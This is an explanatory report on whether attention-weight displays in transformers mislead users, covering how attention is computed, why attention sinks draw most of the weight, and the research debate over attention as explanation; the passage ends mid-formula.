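# Do attention displays mislead users, and do warnings or repairs work better?

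## What does an attention display show?

An attention display is a picture of attention weights, which are numbers that a transformer computes while it processes an input. The transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models, and it uses attention to move information between parts of a text. Tools draw the weights as lines, grids or shaded words. Users often take such a picture as an explanation and assume, for example, that a darkly shaded word must have determined the output.

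*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain predictions at all, yet people still use them widely to debug and analyse models, as *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) observes.

### From tokens to weights

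Before a language model can process a text, a program splits it into tokens. A token may be a word, a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark or a special marker, such as the separator that some models need between two sentences. The model gives each token a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every vector. The original transformer's encoder, the half that processes the input text, had six layers and used vectors of 512 numbers.

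Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer. Each head uses its own learned parameters to compute three shorter vectors from the vector at each position, called the query, key and value. Queries and keys together determine how strongly one position draws on another. A position passes on its value vector when another position attends to it.

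To find the weights for position *i*, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with every key (it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products). It divides each result by the square root of *d*, the length of the key vectors, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

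The attention weight α<sub>i,j</sub> is how much position *i* draws on position *j* in this head, as a share between 0 and 1. All of position *i*'s weights in the head make up its attention row. Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where the gradients used in training are almost zero.

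If a row has only two tokens, with scaled scores of 2 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 8.39, gives weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. Scores of −8 and −10 give exactly the same weights, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. So a weight of 0.88 means that one key matched the query better than the other did, not that it matched well. The weights must also sum to 1 even when no token is relevant to the head. In practice, much of that weight often lands on an attention sink, a token such as the first one that receives a large share mostly regardless of its content.

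The positions a row covers depend on the model. In OpenAI's GPT-2, which generates text from left to right, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's row is a single weight of 1 on itself. In Google's BERT, which processes a whole passage at once, every row covers every token.

The head then uses the row to mix the value vectors:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j} \, v_j$$

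With the weights above, the output is 0.88 times the first value vector plus 0.12 times the second. If the first value vector has length 0.1 and the second has length 5, the first token contributes a vector of length 0.088 and the second a vector of length 0.6, so the token with the smaller weight contributes most of the output. A display of the weights does not show the lengths of the value vectors.

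The layer then joins the outputs of all its heads, multiplies them by another learned matrix and adds the result to the vector already at position *i*. This addition, called the residual connection, lets information move through the model without passing through attention. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately, and the next layer takes the results as its input.

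### How tools draw the weights

The most literal display is a heatmap of one head's attention weights. Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, drew these heatmaps for translation models. Each is a square grid with attending positions as rows and attended positions as columns, shaded from black for a weight of 0 to white for a weight of 1. Their encoder had six layers of 16 heads, so a single sentence produced 96 heatmaps.

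BertViz, an open-source tool by Jesse Vig that runs in a programming notebook, draws lines instead. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes its three views. The head view shows two copies of the text side by side, with lines from the attending tokens on the left to the attended tokens on the right. Colour identifies the head, and a heavier line means a larger weight. When the user selects a token, the display shows only that token's attention weights and shades the words it attends to. For the fragment "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", the display shows one GPT-2 head in which each word attends to the word before it, and another that spreads its weight roughly evenly over the earlier words.

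The model view is a grid of thumbnails, with one row for each layer and one column for each head. A user can scan it for shapes and click on a head to enlarge it. In Vig's example, paraphrase detection, the interesting heads connect the two input sentences and appear in the grid as a cross-hatch. The neuron view shows how individual numbers in the query and key vectors combine into a weight. None of the three views shows the value vectors, which Vig listed among the things he would like to add.

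The simplest attention display to read is the input text with its words shaded by weight. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats this as one kind of highlight explanation, which usually assigns a single importance score to each input token. The scores can come from attention weights, from deleting a token and measuring the change in the output, or from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. The shading can look the same in each case, so users can't tell what a dark word means unless they are told where the scores came from.

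### What the summaries leave out

A transformer produces far more attention weights than anyone can inspect. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers of 16 heads, which makes 384 separate patterns for every input. The smaller version has 144 heads, and *Dodrio* (2021), a paper on another visualisation tool, gives its number of weights as 144 times the square of the number of tokens, or 57,600 for a 20-token sentence. A display with a single shade per word has to leave out nearly all of this detail, usually by showing one layer (often the last) or by averaging over heads.

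Averaging can produce a pattern that no head had. Suppose one head's row over three tokens is 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and another's is 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. The average is 0.475, 0.05 and 0.475, which looks like a head that splits its attention between the outer tokens. Two heads that both split their attention that way would produce the same average.

The differences between heads and layers that a display can hide are large in real models. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured attention in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, over sentences from Wikipedia, excluding attention to the first token. In one head, nouns received 43% of the attention, compared with a mean of 21% over all heads. The five heads that focused most on proper nouns were all in the last three layers, while the five that focused most on determiners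 (words such as "the") were all in the first four. Attention matched grammatical relations best in the middle layers. A display of the last layer alone would therefore give a lopsided picture of the model's attention, and the user would see no sign that anything was missing.

Another problem with a single layer is that its positions no longer stand for single words. By the upper layers, the vector at the position of "nurse" also contains information from the words around it. Mareček and Rosa warned for this reason that attention pictures "may be deceiving", and added that the network after the heads can mix their outputs, use parts of them or leave them unused. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the objection for current models and emphasizes the residual connections, which carry information to later layers without it appearing in any row.

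Showing every head separately doesn't fully solve the problem. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) points out that anyone who analyses heads in isolation may be assuming that no information passes between them, although the model combines their outputs in every layer. A display should probably let users move between levels of detail, which at least shows them that averaging is a choice. *Attention of a Kiss* (2025) describes such a tool for a video-generating model. It opens with an average over all heads and layers, and the user can go down to a single layer or a single head.

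### Three ways to read a row

Suppose that a display shows a heavy line from one token to another. A user may take it to mean any of the following:

- this head drew on that position;
- that token influenced the output;
- that token is the reason for the output.

Only the claim about the head follows from the weight alone. An example from Vig's work shows how easily a reader can go on to assume the others. He gave GPT-2 two prompts that differed in one word: "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" and the same text with "He". The continuations implied that "She" was the nurse and "He" was the doctor. Vig then found a head in which "She" attended strongly to "nurse" and "He" attended more to "doctor".

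The weight shows that the head drew on the position of "nurse", though that position holds more than the word. It does not show whether "nurse" influenced the continuation. For it to have done so, the value vector at that position would have to contribute something, later layers would have to preserve that contribution, and changing the token would have to change the output. The lines in the display provide no evidence about any of these conditions. Vig's pair of prompts does provide evidence that the pronoun influenced the continuation, because the continuation changed when he changed the pronoun. But that evidence does not depend on the attention weights, and it does not show whether this particular head carried the effect.

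An attention display can also understate a token's importance. A token with almost no weight in the displayed row may still matter a great deal, because another head used it or an earlier layer had already copied its content to a position that does receive weight.

Calling a token the reason for an output claims more than saying it influenced the output. A single display for "She" would fit a head that links pronouns to gender and a head that links a pronoun to the nearest person mentioned equally well. Only the second prompt makes the simple distance account unlikely. Sometimes no single token is the reason. In Sun's example, a fact-checking model compares a claim with a piece of evidence. The match between the name "Rodney" in the claim and in the evidence supports the verdict, but separate scores for separate words can't express a match. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues,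 2022) also reports an objection of principle from work by Grimsley and others, that the weights alone cannot serve as a causal explanation because nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the model.

Vig's wording on this point became more cautious within a year. In his first paper on the tool, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, Vig (2019) wrote that attention can help interpret a model's decisions and that the doctor and nurse example suggests gender associations heavily influence the model. In the later paper, he dropped the sentence about influence and acknowledged that attention may have limited value for explaining individual predictions. BertViz's documentation now includes a similar caveat and refers users to other methods for finding out how the input affects predictions.

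### Faithful, plausible, misleading

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they add that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether it is faithful or the model was right.

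A display of one attention head shows that head's weights exactly. Faithfulness becomes a question when someone presents or reads the display as an explanation of why the model produced its output. That explanation can be unfaithful even if every number shown is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees and may vary with the model, the task and the input, so a general verdict on attention displays may be too coarse to be of much use.

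People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg reason that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this wouldn't need the explanation. Better performance by users doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. In their fictional example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights would reflect nothing about how the model decides. The case that worries Jacovi and Goldberg most is a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending and believes a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it.

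An unfaithful display misleads users only if they believe it. In this report, a display misleads users if it makes them believe something false about the model or predict its behaviour worse than they would without the display. For example, Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment by Pruthi and others in which models relied on gendered words but the attention maps hid this reliance, and users wrongly concluded that the models were unbiased.

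Prediction can be tested more directly through forward simulation, a method that Jacovi and Goldberg trace to Doshi-Velez and Kim. People see an input and an explanation, without access to the model, and guess what the model will output. Testing whether the display misleads requires a comparison group that sees the same inputs without the display. If the two groups guess equally well, the display has not improved people's predictions, but it has not made them worse either. When people rate how clear or helpful a display is, their ratings measure its plausibility, and a misleading display may well score highly.

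## Why do a few uninformative tokens take most of the attention?

In most transformers, many heads put most of their attention on a token that carries little meaning, such as a marker at the start of the text, a separator or a full stop. In a display, these attention sinks have the heaviest lines and the darkest shading. A head may attend to a sink only because nothing in the text is relevant to its function, but a user who takes shading for importance might conclude that the model classed a film review as negative because of a punctuation mark.

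### From separators to sinks

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) first described this pattern in detail. The study measured attention in all 144 heads of the smaller BERT model on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Each passage had two paragraphs, with a separator token after each, and at most 128 tokens in total. In layers 6 to 10, the separators received more than half of all attention. If attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens, the two separators would receive about 1/64 of it, so their actual share was more than 30 times as large. Heads in earlier layers attended heavily to the special token at the start of the input, and heads in the last layers attended heavily to full stops and commas.

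Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to a separator is a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. One head in layer 8 supported this reading. It links the direct object of a sentence to its verb and picks the right verb 87% of the time, but words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. The head seems to attend to the separator when it has no object to link. Clark and colleagues also found evidence against another explanation, that separators collect a summary of their paragraph for other positions to read. If they did, their own attention should spread over the whole paragraph, but separators put more than 90% of it on themselves and each other.

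They also measured how much a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's training loss, the number that training tries to reduce. This quantity is a gradient, and from layer 5 onwards it was very small for attention to separators. The formula for a head's output shows one way this can happen. If *L* is the loss, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{i,j}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

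so a token with a short value vector has a small gradient however large its weight is. The gradient only describes a slight change in one weight while the others stay fixed, though. It doesn't show what would happen if the separator were no longer available to the head.

The term "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* by Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), who were trying to make language models work on very long texts. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the memory it needs grows with every token. An obvious way to save memory is to keep the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. When the researchers tried this with Meta's Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book, keeping the last 1,024 tokens, the model predicted the text very poorly. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next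 token, was 5,158. When they kept the book's first four tokens and the last 1,020, perplexity was 5.40.

The first four tokens of a book can hardly be that informative about a passage tens of thousands of tokens later. Xiao and colleagues tested this by replacing them with four line breaks, and perplexity rose only to 5.60. So the model needed some tokens at the start of the text, but it mattered little which ones. In the smaller Llama-2-7B, they found strong attention to the first token in every layer above the bottom two.

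Researchers have since found sinks in many other kinds of transformer. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies and lists the usual locations: special markers in models like BERT, first tokens and delimiters in large language models, and patches of plain background in models that process images.

### Why the weight has to go somewhere

Xiao and colleagues attribute sinks to the softmax. When the head that links objects to verbs computes the row for "quickly", which is not an object, no key matches the query well, but the softmax still makes the weights sum to 1. If the head spread them evenly, it would add the average of all the tokens' value vectors to the vector for "quickly", where that average has no use.

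A sink avoids this because its key scores fairly high against almost any query and its value vector is close to zero. The head can then place most of its weight on the sink and add almost nothing. When a good match appears, its score exceeds the sink's and the weight moves to the match.

For example, suppose the sink's key scores 4 and ten other keys score 0. The softmax gives the sink a weight of about 0.85. If one of the ten keys instead belongs to a matching verb and scores 7, the verb receives about 0.95 and the sink about 0.05. The head can therefore be almost inactive at one position and fully active at the next with the same parameters.

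In a model that reads from left to right, the first token is well placed to become the sink because every later position can attend to it. A token in the middle of the text is available only to the positions after it.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested several parts of this account in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. They found that in Llama-3-8B, the first token's keys and values are both much shorter than those of other tokens. A short key would normally give low scores, because a dot product is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. But the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, so the cosine is large enough to outweigh the short length. They describe the sink as a key bias, meaning that it raises one position's score in much the same way whatever the query is about.

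If that description is right, a model should work equally well with an artificial sink that carries no information. Gu and colleagues trained small language models, with about 60 million parameters excluding word embeddings, and gave every head an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero. They counted a token as a sink in any head where it received more than 0.3 of the attention on average. In an ordinary model of this size, the first token was a sink in 18% of heads. In the modified model, the extra key was a sink in 73% of heads and the first token in none. The modified model's loss was practically the same as the ordinary model's, at 3.72 against 3.73.

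They then repeated the experiment with a fixed, nonzero value vector. When that vector had a length of 20, the extra key was a sink in fewer than 2% of heads, and the first token became a sink again in 26%. This is probably the clearest evidence that a sink's small value vector is part of its function, since a head can't use a token to do nothing if that token adds a large vector.

The requirement that weights sum to 1 also matters. When Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that scores each token independently, sinks nearly disappeared, and they stayed rare in a model with a billion parameters. When the team rescaled those independent scores to sum to 1, sinks came back in 30% of heads. They conclude that the requirement explains sinks "at least partially".

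### Different models build sinks differently

A sink's content matters little, so a model must have some other way of giving one position a key that suits almost every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out how the smallest version of GPT-2 does it. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's vector at the start, and each head adds a fixed vector *b*, the query bias, to every query. If *c<sub>i</sub>* is the part of the query that depends on the text, the score before scaling is

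$$q_i \cdot k_j = c_i \cdot k_j + b \cdot k_j$$

The second term doesn't depend on *i*, so it raises or lowers the score of position *j* by the same amount for every position that attends to it. In most deeper layers, this term is unusually large for the first position. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the first position vector into one with extreme values in three coordinates. The heads in later layers then convert these coordinates into a key that aligns with *b*.

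To test this, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed the model as it processed 300 texts: movie reviews, mathematics problems and code, each cut to 40 tokens. Normally, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position an average weight of 0.563. After some of the changes, the weight was:

- 0.251 without the query bias;
- 0.017 with the second position's vector in place of the first's;
- 0.367 when the keys ignored the three extreme coordinates, and still 0.563 when they ignored three random ones;
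- 0.561 with the first token's own embedding set to zero.

The last result means that the sink came almost entirely from the first word's position, not from the word itself. The first layer's processing of the position vector also mattered. Swapping the processed signals of the first two positions reduced the weight to 0.035, while swapping the raw position vectors left it at 0.557.

None of these parts is essential to transformers in general. Many models with strong sinks have no query bias, and others have no position vectors or no feed-forward networks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different models produce the same pattern with different circuits. They explain how GPT-2 forms its sink, but not why training favours one. They point to two possible reasons. Certain tasks provably require sinks in softmax models, and Barbero and others argue that sinks limit over-mixing, in which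 repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions too similar.

*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a clear difference between Llama and Mistral models, which both place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before every text. When Peng and colleagues removed it, so that an ordinary token came first, the share of heads with a sink at the first position fell only from 94% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B, with almost all of the loss in the first two layers. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 87% to 2%. Llama can rebuild the sink from position alone, while Mistral depends on the BOS token. Peng and colleagues suggest that Mistral never learned a positional sink because its attention covered only a sliding window of recent tokens during training, so the start of a long text fell outside the window.

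Llama has no position vector that it could amplify as GPT-2 does. According to Peng and colleagues, it relies on the fact that the first position can attend only to itself. Its output in the first attention layer is a single value vector, while every later position gets a weighted average of several. Averages of vectors that point in different directions are shorter. If all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine *a* with some common direction, the expected squared length of a position's output is

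$$a^2 + (1 - a^2)\sum_j p_j^2$$

where the *p<sub>j</sub>* are the weights in its row. For the first position the sum is 1, and so is the expected length. For an even row over ten tokens the sum is 0.1. Real rows are uneven, but the lengths in Llama-3.1-8B do fall, from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at the position 64 places later. The feed-forward networks in the first two layers then amplify the difference into a large vector that points the same way for every text.

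This account also fits an odd result from Gu and colleagues, who found that sinks vanish in Llama models when the text is a single token repeated throughout. Averaging identical vectors doesn't shorten them, so the first position doesn't stand out.

### How much a sink adds

Small value vectors at the sink are common in current language models. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with one to seven billion parameters. In each, the sink's value vector was typically 5% to 30% of the usual length for its head.

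An invented example shows how this can affect a display. Suppose that a model classifies the review "The film was dull" as negative, with BOS in front of the text, and that a tool displays one head's attention weights from the final position. The sizes below are the lengths of the projected value vectors, meaning the value vectors after multiplication by the layer's output matrix. They measure how much each token would add to the vector at the final position if its weight were 1.

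| Token (invented example) | Attention weight | Size of projected value vector | Weight × size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| The | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| film | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| was | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| dull | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 |

The last column gives the furthest that each token can move the head's output in any direction. "Dull" can move it by up to 0.30, almost four times as far as BOS (0.08), and even "film" can move it slightly further than BOS. A user who compares the shading would think that BOS mattered eight times as much as "dull", because BOS gets 80% of the attention and "dull" gets 10%. Kobayashi and others base a measure of influence on this kind of product, but a large product, like a large weight, doesn't show that a token affected the classification.

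Real sinks sometimes contribute more than any other token. Mudarisov and colleagues multiplied each token's attention weight by the size of its value vector in many rows and recorded which token had the largest product. In about 60% of heads in Llama-3.2-1B and about half in Gemma-7B, that token was most often the sink. In the other three models, the most common pattern among heads was for the largest product to fall on various tokens in the rest of the text. A sink can have the largest product despite its short value vector if its weight is high enough. For example, a sink with a weight of 0.95 and a value vector 30% of the usual length contributes about 0.29 of a typical value vector, while all the other tokens together contribute at most about 0.05 if their vectors have the usual length. Tool designers therefore can't assume that a sink contributes less than its neighbours.

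Mudarisov and colleagues also found that the sink's value vector points slightly away from those of the other tokens, with median cosines between −0.1 and −0.2. They interpret this as a small subtraction from what the other tokens add, so attending to the sink is not quite a no-op. Each subtraction presumably has little effect, since the vector is short and nearly at right angles to the others.

### Sinks that broadcast

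Some sinks have value vectors of ordinary size. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish sinks with small value vectors, which let a head do almost nothing, from broadcasting sinks, which send much the same vector to many positions. Both appear as a dark vertical stripe in an attention display.

They first trained tiny models on tasks that call for one behaviour or the other. In one task, a single head had to copy its input for some tokens and output nothing for the rest. For the rest, the model learned to direct attention to a token whose value vector had shrunk almost to zero. It could instead have spread its attention over several tokens whose value vectors cancelled out, but it did not do so in any run. In the other task, the model had to pick out one token and add a transformed copy of it to every position. It learned to concentrate attention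 on that token, whose value vector stayed as long as the others'.

Once a sink takes nearly all the weight, only a small value can keep a head quiet. Fesser and colleagues prove a bound for this. If the sink's weight is at least 1 − ε, no value vector is longer than *V*, and the head's output is no longer than δ, then the length of the sink's value vector is at most

$$\frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

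If the sink's attention weight is 0.95, no value vector is longer than 1, and the output is no longer than 0.1, then the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 0.16.

Both kinds of sink appeared in DINOv2, a pretrained model that divides an image into patches and treats them as tokens. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Sinks in the deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length, and their heads added a vector that pointed in nearly the same direction at every position and varied mainly in length.

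Fesser and colleagues then changed the sinks and measured the effect on the model's final description of each patch. Setting a sink's value to zero had a large effect for broadcasting sinks but little effect for small-value sinks. Replacing a broadcasting sink's value with one from a different image's sink changed relatively little, so these sinks seem to contribute something less specific than the word "broadcast" suggests. In the heads the researchers tested, the sink mostly added a similar vector for every image. They showed a sink distributing information about the particular input only in the artificial task.

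Their evidence from pretrained models is limited to vision and may not carry over to the most common sink in language models. In a model that reads from left to right, BOS can attend only to itself, so its vectors are the same in every text and can't broadcast anything about the text that follows. A later full stop or line break could broadcast information about the text before it, because it has drawn on earlier tokens. BERT's separators could also broadcast information, since they can attend to the whole passage, although Clark and colleagues found little sign that they gather information from it.

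For a display, it seems better to define a sink by its attention weights alone and to consider its contribution separately. Su and colleagues define a sink as having both high attention and low contribution. Under that definition, a broadcasting sink might not count as a sink, and nobody could identify a sink from the attention weights alone.

### What removing a sink does

The effect of removing a sink depends on what exactly is removed. In the invented example, setting the value vector of BOS to zero changes the head's output by 0.08 and leaves everything else the same. Fesser and colleagues found that this did little harm to their vision model for small-value sinks.

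Taking the sink out of the softmax is much more disruptive, because the remaining weights must then sum to 1. In the example, they all grow fivefold. The weight of "dull" rises from 0.10 to 0.50 and its contribution from 0.30 to 1.50. Every head that relied on the sink to keep its adjustment small now makes a large one. Xiao and colleagues say this is why Llama-2-13B collapsed when its store no longer held the first tokens. Without those tokens, perplexity rose from about 12 to 18 in Falcon-7B, but from 15 to 460 in MPT-7B.

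Deleting the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token from the input lets the model adjust. When Peng and colleagues removed BOS, the loss of Llama-3.1-8B on short texts rose from 2.66 to 2.79. The loss of Mistral-7B fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, even though nearly all its first-position sinks disappeared. The attention may have moved to another sink, since the sink figures cover only the first position. Models can also learn to work without a first-position sink. Peng and colleagues trained models with a modified form of attention, and these had almost no first-position sinks but scored about two percentage points higher on average than their standard models.

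So a sink can be important to the computation without being a reason for the answer. Llama-2-13B needed a few tokens at the start of its book, but it did almost as well when four line breaks replaced them, which contain nothing that would favour one next word over another. BOS has the same key and value vectors in the invented review as it would in front of "The film was brilliant", so it can't explain why the model calls one review negative and the other positive. The weight on BOS can still differ between the two reviews, because it depends on how well the other keys match the query. If that weight is large, the head is probably drawing little from the words of the review at that position.

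## Do attention weights explain a model's predictions?

A heavy attention weight on a sink is weak evidence that the sink's content affected the prediction. When the weight falls on an ordinary word such as "dull", it looks like stronger evidence, but researchers have disputed since 2019 whether it is.

The first experiments mostly used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and updates a vector called the hidden state at each one. The networks in these experiments usually read the text in both directions, so the hidden state at each word could contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer then computed one weight per word, used these weights to average the hidden states, and passed the average to a final layer, which made the prediction. Each prediction had only one attention row, so researchers didn't have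 to choose which head or layer to display.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. They tested both ideas on seven text classification datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They also used four question-answering datasets and one for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

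For the first test, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradients computed with the attention weights held fixed, and by leave-one-out, which means deleting a word and measuring how much the output changes. They then compared the attention ranking with each of the other two using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and a τ of 0 means that they are unrelated. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

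For the recurrent models, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the class. It was 0.37 for long film reviews. The average τ between attention and leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Jain and Wallace then replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processes each word separately, and the average τ with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that the recurrent network causes the mismatch. The model computes a weight for a hidden state that may reflect every word in the text, but the display attaches that weight to a single word.

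Jain and Wallace acknowledge that Kendall's τ has a weakness here. Most words in a long text hardly matter, so much of the statistic may reflect the arbitrary order of unimportant words. But this noise should also affect the comparison between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two measures generally agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. Attention may still pick out the same few most important words as they do and disagree only about the rest.

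For the second test, they kept the trained model and its hidden states but replaced the attention weights. First, they shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times. The prediction often hardly changed, even when one word had originally received most of the weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, they found weights that were almost as different from the originals as two sets of weights can be.

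In one case, a model judged a film review negative and put a large weight on "waste". When alternative weights emphasized "was" instead, the model still gave the review a 1% probability of being positive.

Some simple algebra shows why such weights are easy to find. Let *h<sub>t</sub>* be the hidden state at word *t*, and let θ be the vector of numbers that the final layer uses to turn the average hidden state into a score. Then the score, apart from a constant, is

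$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t, \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

so the prediction depends only on a weighted average of the numbers *s<sub>t</sub>*. Suppose that three words have values of −3, −4 and −5. If the second word gets all the weight, the score is −4. If the first and third words get half each, the score is also −4. The two displays would have no shaded word in common, but the predictions would be identical. A film review in the larger of the two review datasets has 179 words on average, which allows far more combinations.

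In the formula, the value *s<sub>t</sub>* can be positive or negative, but the weight α<sub>t</sub> can't be negative, so a word that counts against the prediction can be shaded as darkly as one that supports it.

The model's predictions of diabetes from discharge summaries were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed these predictions considerably, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same result. Jain and Wallace think that a few words in these summaries indicate the diagnosis so clearly that the model needs to attend to them.

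### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked a narrower question. They tested only whether attention ranks the hidden states by their importance to the decision, not whether a hidden state still represents its own word. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of film, product and business reviews. Some models attended to all the words at once. Others attended first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and for these Serrano and Smith tested only the sentence weights.

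They set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. The results for the sentence-level recurrent models were as follows:

| Dataset | Class changed after removal of the most attended sentence | Class changed after removal of a random other sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 10.3% | 5.4% |
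| Yelp | 10.4% | 3.4% |

The most attended sentence clearly mattered more often than a random one. But removing it left the decision unchanged for at least 85% of texts, even though these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. Serrano and Smith suggest, as a partial explanation, that the evidence may be spread over the text. A question about sport might mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to identify the topic.

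To allow for this, they removed items one at a time, starting with the highest weight, until the decision changed, then repeated the process in other orders. If another order changes the decision after fewer removals, the items with the highest attention weights aren't the smallest set on which the decision depends. One of these orders used the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 models whose hidden states mixed information between positions, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

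Ranking positions by gradient has an advantage because the gradient takes account of the vector at each position. If a vector hardly affects the output, its weight has a small gradient even when the weight is large, as with attention sinks.

Mixing also made a large difference in Serrano and Smith's tests. When a recurrent network had mixed information across the whole text, they often had to remove a large share of the items before the decision changed. They had to remove fewer when each position drew only on its close neighbours, and fewer still when there was no mixing. Without mixing, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance and is not a fail-safe indicator of it.

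### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the low correlations convincing but rejected the experiments with alternative weights. One of their two objections was that Jain and Wallace set the new weights by hand, separately for each text, whereas a model computes its weights using parameters it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace therefore never showed that any trained model would produce those weights.

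The other objection was that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". Suppose a review calls a film dull in one sentence and a waste of time in another, and either sentence would be enough for a negative verdict. If a model relies on the first sentence, that sentence isn't a false explanation just because the second would also have been enough.

This argument works well for two sentences that both express a negative opinion, but less well for "waste" and "was", because "was" is not a second reason to call a film bad. The hidden state at "was" may contain information about "waste". If so, the alternative weights are reasonable for the model, but displaying them would mislead a reader.

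Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, using recurrent models and six of Jain and Wallace's classification datasets.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention at all. They trained versions that gave every word the same weight and compared F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and measure how well a model finds the positive cases without raising false alarms. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 for the other. They dropped both news datasets, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One of those datasets had given Jain and Wallace their lowest correlations.

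That criticism of the datasets is fair, but it doesn't help someone looking at an attention display. A model that doesn't need attention still computes attention weights, and a tool will draw them the same way as any others.

Their second test measured how much attention weights vary by chance, using eight models that differed only in their random starting values. For short film reviews, the weights stayed much the same. For discharge summaries without a diabetes diagnosis, they varied widely, which makes it less surprising that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights for those texts. This variation might mean that the weights are arbitrary, or that equally good models reach the same decision in different ways. In the second case, a faithful display should differ from model to model.

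For the third test, they took the weights from a trained recurrent model and used them in a simpler network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help the simpler network too. The fourth test involved training an adversary, a complete second model that tries to make the same predictions as the first with different attention weights. For each text, training minimises

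$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

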